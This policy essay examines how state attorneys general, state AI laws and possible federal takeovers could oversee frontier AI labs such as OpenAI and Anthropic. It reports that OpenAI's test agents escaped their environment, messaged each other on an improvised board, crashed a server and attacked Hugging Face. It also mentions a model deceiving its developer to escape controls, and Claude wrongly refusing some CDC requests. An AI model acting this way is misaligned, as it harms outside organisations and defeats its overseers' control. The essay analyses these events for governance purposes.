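| Directors | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The power comes from special "Class N" shares, which the nonprofit's board may choose to give up |
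| Safety duty | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money | The terms don't define a safety and security issue |
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the nonprofit and can require precautions, up to halting a release | The terms promise it no staff of its own |
| Separate directors | The committee's chair and, within a year, at least one other director serve only on the nonprofit's board | Everyone else may serve on both boards |
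| Big changes | The nonprofit must approve a sale of the company, a change of mission and most new shares that can elect directors | Largely the same people sit on both sides |
| Notice | California gets 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside the state | Notice is not a veto |
| Reporting | The company publishes a yearly report on its mission; its executives meet California officials every quarter | No deadline for reporting accidents |
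| Remedies | A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone | No fixed fines |

The safety duty is the most unusual of these terms. Suppose three more months of testing would cost OpenAI $5 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary company would have to take that loss seriously, but OpenAI's directors must disregard it when deciding a safety question. They may still consider whether a delay serves the mission. A director who believes that humanity will do better if OpenAI stays ahead of careless rivals can vote for an early release without mentioning money, and it would be hard to prove in court that the director had another motive.

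The Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions even when a model is within the company's own risk limits. The strongest precaution the memorandum names is halting a release. Because the committee also oversees how the company develops models, it may be able to halt a training run or an internal test, but the text is unclear. A separate contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. OpenAI had to send that contract to Bonta but has not published it.

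Under these terms, neither attorney general can order OpenAI to stop a model. They can check that the committee keeps its powers, and they can sue if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duty. A judge can then order the directors to comply and, in serious cases, remove them, but a lawsuit is a slow way to deal with a dangerous model.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen doubted that the nonprofit would use its position. He called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

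### What happened when OpenAI's agents escaped

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its questions had held up others. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports this testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance. Kolter said that nobody had resisted. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, or why.

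The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test, because the models were still inside the company. According to the same review, OpenAI's agents were leaving each other messages on an improvised internal board by May 12. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a security test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

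The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. Ten expert staff at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, or 0.002 percent of the nonprofit's stake, which had grown to nearly $200 billion by September 2026.

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on all 20 commitments. It found clear compliance with 5 and presumed compliance with 8 more because nothing suggested otherwise. It considered 3 possibly broken, including the safety duty, and 1 only partly met. The other 3 were too early or too obscure to judge. One of these was the promise to appoint a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had about a month left to name that person. The reviewers are campaigners who opposed the restructuring,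 but they say plainly where they are presuming. Outsiders could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments, a serious weakness in a deal meant to protect the public.

The attorneys general reacted faster than Congress. In early August, 15 of them wrote to OpenAI, complaining that the company had never confirmed that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026). California served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware served its own about a year after approving OpenAI's restructuring (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

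California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and of misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators the details. No court has ruled on these claims.

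The suit names both the nonprofit and the company, but its caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than charity law or the 2025 agreement. This may be because a misleading statement is easier to prove than a director's motive. Unfair competition law also allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, or about $42.5 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions the agents took against Hugging Face. Even the larger sum is tiny for a company worth $850 billion, and a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more.

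California had a right to quarterly meetings and "timely information", but it needed subpoenas and a lawsuit to pursue basic facts about the incidents. A resident evaluator with access to the agent logs could have looked up those facts.

### The share sale and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. As long as the nonprofit keeps its Class N shares and their rights, an ordinary sale doesn't trigger the 21-day notice. The safety duty would also survive, since it is in the company's charter. But thousands of new shareholders would want a return, which would put pressure on directors who sit on both boards. The nonprofit should name more directors of its own before the sale, while it still has only private investors to persuade.

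OpenAI's proposal to give the US government 5 percent of the company also raises a question of charity law, because OpenAI hasn't said whose shares it would give. If the shares came from the nonprofit, its stake would fall from about 26 percent to 21 percent, while Microsoft and the other investors would lose nothing. The attorneys general would then have good reason to object, because a charity would be giving up shares for a gift that mainly helps the business.

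Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated to it, brought his own lawsuit, claiming that the company had betrayed its charitable mission. A jury rejected the suit in 2026, according to a PBS headline. The verdict doesn't bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. The trial still helped them by producing Kolter's testimony.

### How far the method reaches

OpenAI is the only leading American lab that a charity controls. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Google and Meta are ordinary companies.

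| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom directors serve | The mission alone on safety; a balance of mission and profit on other matters | A balance of profit, the public benefit and the people affected | Shareholders |
| Main outside check | The nonprofit and its safety committee | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None with a public purpose |
| Who can sue over the public purpose | Attorneys general, and large shareholders | Shareholders with a big enough stake | Nobody |
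| Does charity law apply? | Yes | No | No |
| Do consumer law and state AI laws apply? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. In a private company worth $850 billion, a 2 percent stake is worth $17 billion. After a listing, anyone with $2 million in shares can sue, so Anthropic's public sale in November 2026 greatly increased the number of people who can. Customers, employees and people harmed by a model still can't sue on this ground unless they own enough shares.

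Even a shareholder who qualifies to sue will probably lose. Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision and reach a balance that a sensible person could accept. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow development only if the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. A judge would almost certainly accept that policy as a reasonable balance, whether or not it is safe.

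The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors, is supposed to make up for this weakness. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders hold a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trust is also not a charity, so no attorney general supervises it as one.

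A public benefit corporation can drop its public purpose. In Delaware, this takes only a majority of the voting shares, unless the company's charter requires more. Musk's xAI, a Nevada company, gave up its public benefit status in 2024 without announcing it. OpenAI's mission is much better protected, because changing it would require the nonprofit's consent and 21 days' notice to California.

For ordinary companies, attorneys general have to rely on general laws. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly hiding ChatGPT's risks from the public (Fortune, 2026), and a state could bring a similar case against Google or Meta. Four advocacy groups have already asked a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition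 Law* (2026). Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property themselves, which an attorney general doesn't have to do.

Shareholders of an ordinary company can sue directors who ignore a serious legal risk. Boeing's directors settled such a case over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million in 2021. But the directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing rather than to the families of people killed in the crashes, because these suits protect the company's value.

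### The new state AI laws

States have begun to write rules that apply to every large lab, whatever its legal form. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. These labs must publish a safety framework and follow it, and report on each new model when they release it. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties on labs, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than two hours' revenue for a lab that earns $5 billion a year.

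A lab must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is injured or killed, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts only if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might meet the second definition, but many of the 80 incidents that California alleges probably meet neither. The legislature should make any unauthorized access to another organization's computers reportable.

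SB 53 can also encourage labs to promise less, because it punishes them for breaking their own frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the company's older Preparedness Framework. The older framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger until suitable safeguards are in place, and it covers models in internal use. The new one omits that commitment and mostly covers models that customers use. If the statute set a minimum standard, labs would no longer benefit from making their frameworks vague.

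New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline, giving labs 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the labs. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315.

None of this gives ordinary people a right to sue a lab for a weak framework. For another kind of AI law, rules on companion chatbots, New York leaves enforcement to the attorney general, while California may let users bring class actions, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The attorney general is probably the better choice for catastrophic risk, since few users could show that a dangerous model had harmed them before the catastrophe happened. But the law may then go unenforced if that one official declines to act.

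### The fight over preemption

Congress can override these state laws, which is called preemption. Federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so.

Companies have a reasonable case for a federal ceiling on state AI rules. Fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, and Californians would in effect be choosing rules for people in Ohio, who can't vote in California. So far the case is stronger in theory than in practice, because New York modeled much of its law on California's and OpenAI wrote one framework for both California and Europe.

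Attempts in Congress to impose a federal ceiling on state AI laws have repeatedly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long freeze on those laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act set a ceiling, but its November revision set a floor instead, as the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts do.

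*Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) reported that 26 attorneys general, including one Republican, asked Congress in September to regulate the most advanced AI systems immediately. They see a federal law as an addition to their own powers, not a replacement.

A federal floor is better than a ceiling while federal oversight is untested. If Congress does want a ceiling, it should take effect only when the federal duties do, because the federal bills would be slow to start working and a ceiling that applied immediately would leave labs with no binding safety rules in the meantime. The law should also say explicitly that it does not preempt state charity, consumer and corporate law. Otherwise OpenAI could argue that its promises to Delaware and California amount to state AI regulation.

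### Where state officials are strong and weak

The president can't dismiss state attorneys general or tell them to drop a case, so they can pursue a case against an AI company even while the White House is negotiating with it over shares, chips and military contracts. Attorneys general from both parties have taken an interest in AI, including Republicans in Iowa, Alabama and Florida and Democrats in California and Delaware.

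State attorneys general have many lawyers but few people who can test a frontier model. California's agreement with OpenAI lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review changes that require 21 days' notice, such as a merger. OpenAI and California could extend that clause to safety incidents, such as an escaped model, with a one-page amendment.

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, which gives these officials a mandate and a reason to seek attention. The closest precedent is from Pennsylvania, where the charitable trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company decided to sell it in 2002. Amid fears for local jobs, the state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, got a court order to stop the sale, and the trust gave up. The case shows that an attorney general can block a charity's decision about a company it controls,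 though the school for poor children that the trust supports might have been better off with the money.

Alabama's investigation of OpenAI shows how an aggressive official can do harm. The state subpoenaed the names of everyone at the company who raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Weeks earlier, Alabama had signed a letter asking OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. Employees who expect their names to end up in a state file may keep quiet next time. Investigators could ask for the warnings first and seek a name only when they need a witness.

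The same letter told OpenAI to stop tests that push models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it had them under control. A short halt is sensible, but a long one would keep everyone, including the government, from learning what the models can do.

States also compete for companies, and an official who wants a company to stay has a reason not to push it too hard. The first commitment in the California agreement is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the introduction praises the jobs and tax revenue it brings. On the day of the settlement, Delaware's governor celebrated OpenAI's choice of Delaware as its corporate home in *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (Delaware Office of the Governor, 2025).

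An ordinary company can reincorporate in another state fairly easily, as Tesla and SpaceX did when they moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A charity has more difficulty escaping oversight this way, because its assets remain tied to their purpose wherever it goes, and California's supervision depends on a charity's business and assets in the state rather than on where it is incorporated. State AI laws are harder still to escape, since they can apply to any lab that offers its models to people in the state.

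Much of the arrangement with OpenAI is also not public. California published the memorandum, but not the contract that defines the committee's approval right or anything said in the regular meetings. Each year, the attorneys general could publish which commitments they have checked and how, without revealing trade secrets.

### How state oversight scores

The ratings compare the OpenAI terms with the state AI laws, using SB 53 as the model.

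| Test | OpenAI terms | State AI laws | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fail | Fail | Neither requires a lab to keep out a foreign intelligence service |
| Sight | Fail | Fail, narrowly | California had to sue for details of OpenAI's incidents; SB 53 requires reports, but often too late and with a narrow definition |
| Stopping | Fail, narrowly | Fail | OpenAI's committee can halt a release but no official can; SB 53 provides for fines, not stop orders |
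| Racing | Fail | Fail | A lab that takes extra time over safety still falls behind |
| Legitimacy | Fail | Partial | Two officials negotiated the terms without a vote; legislatures passed the laws, which have yet to survive a change of party |
| Concentration | Pass | Pass | Labs stay independent, and the heaviest duties fall on large ones |
| Political misuse | Partial | Partial | Elected officials choose whom to pursue, but they have to prove their case in court |
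| Talent and competition | Pass | Pass | Neither gives researchers much reason to leave |
| Secrecy | Pass | Pass | Neither hides more than labs hid before, and both require some public reports |
| Provocation | Pass | Pass | Beijing has little reason to see a state consumer or charity lawyer as a military threat |

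## Judging whether partial control lasts or leads to takeover

State attorneys general can sue an AI lab but can't take it over. The federal government could if Congress agreed. Most of the measures it might try first would give it staff inside the labs, legal powers over them, or a share of their profits. Supporters and critics disagree about whether such measures make a takeover less likely or make one easier to carry out.

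A takeover here means the state makes a lab's main decisions, such as which models to train, when to release them and who runs the company. It could do that without owning the lab, much as it controls Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

### The rival claims

Supporters claim that partial measures substitute for a takeover. If officials can already find out what unreleased models can do, stop a dangerous one and make labs protect their weights, they gain little by running the company themselves. A government with those powers should then be less likely to take over a lab than one without them.

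Some critics think partial measures lead to full state control because they create offices whose staff look for more to do, accustom companies to obeying, and make agencies depend on particular labs. Others think the measures make no difference, because a sufficiently frightened government will take full control whatever arrangements it already has.

These criticisms have different implications for whether partial measures are worthwhile. If the measures are stepping stones to takeover, every inspector and every government-held share has the hidden drawback of making takeover more likely. If takeover depends on fear instead, the measures are still worth having for whatever protection they give in the meantime.

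In a comment on Cheng and Katzke's essay about soft nationalization, a reader called Akash argued that expense and lawsuits would deter a government that regarded AI as a normal technology, but that one very worried about superintelligence would find a way around them. The result would be nationalization or something that looked the same in practice.

Cheng and Katzke argued that the government probably wants only some kinds of control, since it cares much more about cyberattacks, weapons and what reaches China than about consumer products. They also thought its involvement would probably grow over two to five years rather than a few months.

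Their answer assumes that officials can separate the uses of AI they care about from the rest. That gets harder as models become more general, since a model that helps a bank write software can also search that software for security flaws. Akash's argument also has a gap, because a frightened government might simply order labs to stop training. It would take over only if it also believed it could run the work better than the companies do.

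### The cases for full public ownership and for no state control

Some writers favor a full government takeover. Spencer Ackerman objects to leaving a weapon of mass destruction with oligarchs, and his objection applies to any private owner, however closely the government inspects it. US practice partly supports him, since private firms build fighter jets but the government owns its nuclear warheads and the plants that assemble them. However, hundreds of millions of people use AI models for ordinary work, whereas warheads have no civilian customers.

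In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the government should take over the labs if they fail financially. They say the labs make useful products but may never make a lasting profit, because models go out of date within months and competitors give similar ones away. Under their proposal, the companies would become national labs, the government would run their computing as a public utility, Congress would oversee the work, and pay would fall to civil service levels.

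Their condition has not been met, since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. But safety measures would not prevent a takeover by this route, because a lab with perfect security and resident evaluators can still go bankrupt and need a rescue.

Supporters of public ownership may want regulation alongside it. Portside, for example, reprinted an essay in favor of both ordinary federal regulation and the nationalization of key parts of AI.

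Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, makes the broadest case against state control. He argues that outright ownership and milder steps such as equity stakes bring the same dangers, because both assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. His best evidence concerns regulatory capture. The economist Alfred Kahn observed that officials responsible for an industry's performance come to protect its existing companies. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air fares and routes, and concluded that the only cure was to abolish the board.

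Congress did so, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The case supports Thierer's point about capture but not the idea that all state control leads to the same outcome. Federal officials controlled fares for about four decades, even after the controls had stopped being useful, and the government never nationalized the airlines.

Thierer would accept taxes and regulations that apply to companies generally. His approach would avoid many opportunities for favoritism, but it would leave officials without formal powers over AI. In an emergency, they may improvise with whatever other powers they can find, as they did with Fable 5.

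The administration's purchases of stakes in companies give the stepping-stone argument some support. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that the federal government held stakes in 20 private companies by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), though others dispute the figure. That month Alex Karp, head of the defense software company Palantir, warned other executives that "the momentum" was with people who want to nationalize the labs, Fortune reported. Sam Altman has said that nationalization doesn't seem very likely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism. Both men have businesses to protect, so their predictions are weak evidence.

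### Three American takeovers

Federal officials had regulated the railways for 30 years when the United States entered the First World War. War traffic then jammed the lines, and President Woodrow Wilson took control of them on December 28, 1917, under a law Congress had passed the year before. The companies kept their property and received a guaranteed payment based on their recent earnings.

In March 1918 Congress required the government to return the railways within 21 months of ratifying a peace treaty. William McAdoo, who ran them for the government, asked for five more years, and the rail unions campaigned for permanent public ownership. Congress agreed to neither. The companies got their railways back on March 1, 1920, after the government had lost more than $1 billion. The law that set the terms of the return also gave the regulator new powers over mergers, minimum rates and the sale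 of shares, so the government kept more control than it had before the takeover.

The federal government had no office set up to run General Motors when the company ran out of money in 2008. It lent the company money from a fund meant for banks. Officials pushed out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, in March 2009, and that July the Treasury took 60.8 percent of the reorganized company. The Obama administration promised to sell the shares as soon as practical and to vote them only on a few major questions. The Treasury cut its holding to about a third in November 2010 and sold its last shares on December 9, 2013. It lost about $10.5 billion of the $49.5 billion it had put in.

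The government's control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac has lasted. Congress gave a new housing regulator stronger powers over the two mortgage companies on July 30, 2008, partly to calm investors. The regulator used those powers 38 days later to take control of both companies as their conservator. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called the arrangement a time out.

The federal conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac has lasted eighteen years and hasn't ended. The Treasury put about $190 billion into the companies and had received about $300 billion from them by 2019. They support roughly half of American home loans, so any plan to release them risks making mortgages more expensive. In the Anthropic dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California excluded the actions of Fannie and Freddie's regulator as conservator from its injunction (*Order on Cross Motions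 for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

### What separates control that ended from control that stayed

In all three cases the crisis came first, and the existing arrangements didn't prevent a takeover. The railways and the mortgage companies already had regulators. This fits Akash's argument. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also fit the stepping-stone argument, since a new office used its new powers over them within 38 days. But General Motors shows that a government can take over a company without such an office.

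Takeovers seem inevitable if we look only at cases that ended in one. After the Three Mile Island accident, the government expanded its inspections of nuclear plants but left the plants with their owners. Supporters of partial measures can fairly count this as a success. Officials were alarmed, but they already had a regulator with real authority, and strengthening it was enough.

In both takeovers that ended, the government was losing money, it had said publicly that its control was temporary, and private owners or investors were ready to take the companies back. The conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had no deadline, and the companies brought in money and supported a market that politicians were afraid to disturb. The law also bars courts from restraining most of what the conservator does, and the Supreme Court enforced that bar in 2021.

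Three cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, and none involved a product the government considered dangerous in itself. The railway emergency ended with the war, and General Motors became profitable again. But fear of AI could grow with every new model, which would make it harder for any government to declare the emergency over.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also put great pressure on a lab without owning any of it. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn the Pentagon demanded a new contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable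 enough for such weapons, and existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he might designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it comply. Using the Act would mean treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

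Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic received the formal letter on March 4. The same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed about a new contract and said the two sides were "very close". Michael is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which oversees the White House accord that Anthropic signed.

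The orders harmed Anthropic before any court had ruled. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the orders, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | San Francisco district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
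| Law | Section 3252, on suppliers to sensitive military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | March 26: suspended the orders | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: struck down the orders | September 25: upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond first. The government's only justification was a four-page memo in which it complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his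 constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for blacklisting Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer similarly objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

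The worry has some basis, because although Anthropic can't switch off a model that the military is running, its training could make the model refuse a request. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The risk of refusals is a good reason to test a model thoroughly or buy a different one, but it doesn't justify stopping a contractor from using Claude in non-military work. As Lawfare argues, the government can drop a supplier without extraordinary powers.

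The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products in early October, after missing a late August target because so many systems contained Claude, Jeong (2026) reported for the Korean site iNews24. It has expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI instead. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

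Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the Pentagon as a customer. The dispute probably went no further because the Pentagon had other labs it could use. If Anthropic had been the only frontier lab, officials would have had to accept its terms or force it to change them, and they would have been much more tempted to use the Defense Production Act. Keeping several labs in business therefore reduces the risk of a government takeover as well as the concentration of power.

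In a more recent case, the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on November 23, 2026, less than two weeks after he resigned over reports about his personal conduct. The board cited input from the US government when it said that his return posed no risk to national security. Trump claimed credit for the return (NPR, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, 2026). His claim doesn't prove that he decided the matter. If he did influence it, he had a say in a choice that a company's directors normally make, as officials did when they removed Wagoner from General Motors.

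### Safeguards that make control easier to end

Any special power over labs, including a safety golden share, should expire on a fixed calendar date unless Congress renews it. The 1918 limit on government control of the railways was 21 months from the ratification of a peace treaty, which the Senate then rejected. The 21 months had not begun when the railways went back to their owners, and they were returned on time only because Wilson and Congress wanted it.

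Congress could also write the terms of an emergency takeover in advance, since a frightened government may attempt one anyway. The law could limit a takeover to six months, set a formula for compensation and require the government to return the company afterwards. Officials might be quick to use such a law, as they were in 2008, so it should require Congress to vote before each takeover. Congress can do that within days in an emergency.

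Court review has to be fast to be useful. Anthropic waited 17 days for its first relief in San Francisco. In Washington it waited 200 days for a ruling, and by then the Pentagon had almost finished replacing Anthropic. Congress should send all challenges to one court and give it 30 days to decide. Officials should have to show evidence about the specific company and, unless the danger is immediate, hear its answer before they act. They also shouldn't be able to punish a lab under a second law for conduct that a court has already found lawful.

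Different people should appoint the inspectors, the officials who issue orders and any government directors on a lab's board, so that it is harder for one person to gather all these powers. A fixed term for an agency's head gives only weak protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the president can dismiss the director of the housing regulator at will. The longest and most severe orders should therefore require approval from someone the president can't dismiss, such as a judge.

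Officials should publish their reasons with their orders. Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions on social media, but Anthropic didn't see the documents behind the formal designation until after it had sued. Secret evidence can go to the court and to senior legislators of both parties.

The history of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also suggests that a government shouldn't profit from keeping control. Once it has recovered its costs, any further profits during a temporary takeover should stay in the company or go to its owners.

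### Warning signs

These signs would suggest that partial control is turning into a takeover. Anyone can check them in public records or news reports.

| Sign | Where to look | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials keep renewing an emergency order | Published orders | Congress has passed no such power, but the July FRONTIER Act sets no limit on renewals |
| A law keeps labs out of court | Bills and statutes | The July FRONTIER Act would allow only constitutional challenges to provisional orders |
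| An agency can't replace a lab within six months | Contract notices and removal deadlines | The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude |
| Officials help choose a company's chief executive | Company statements | Trump says he did so at Nvidia |
| The federal budget depends on income from labs | Budget documents | Not yet, though a large public stake could change this |

A single sign may have an innocent explanation. For example, the Pentagon's slow removal of Claude may only show that the software was useful. If several signs appear in the same year, Congress should refuse to renew the government's powers until officials explain how they plan to give them up.
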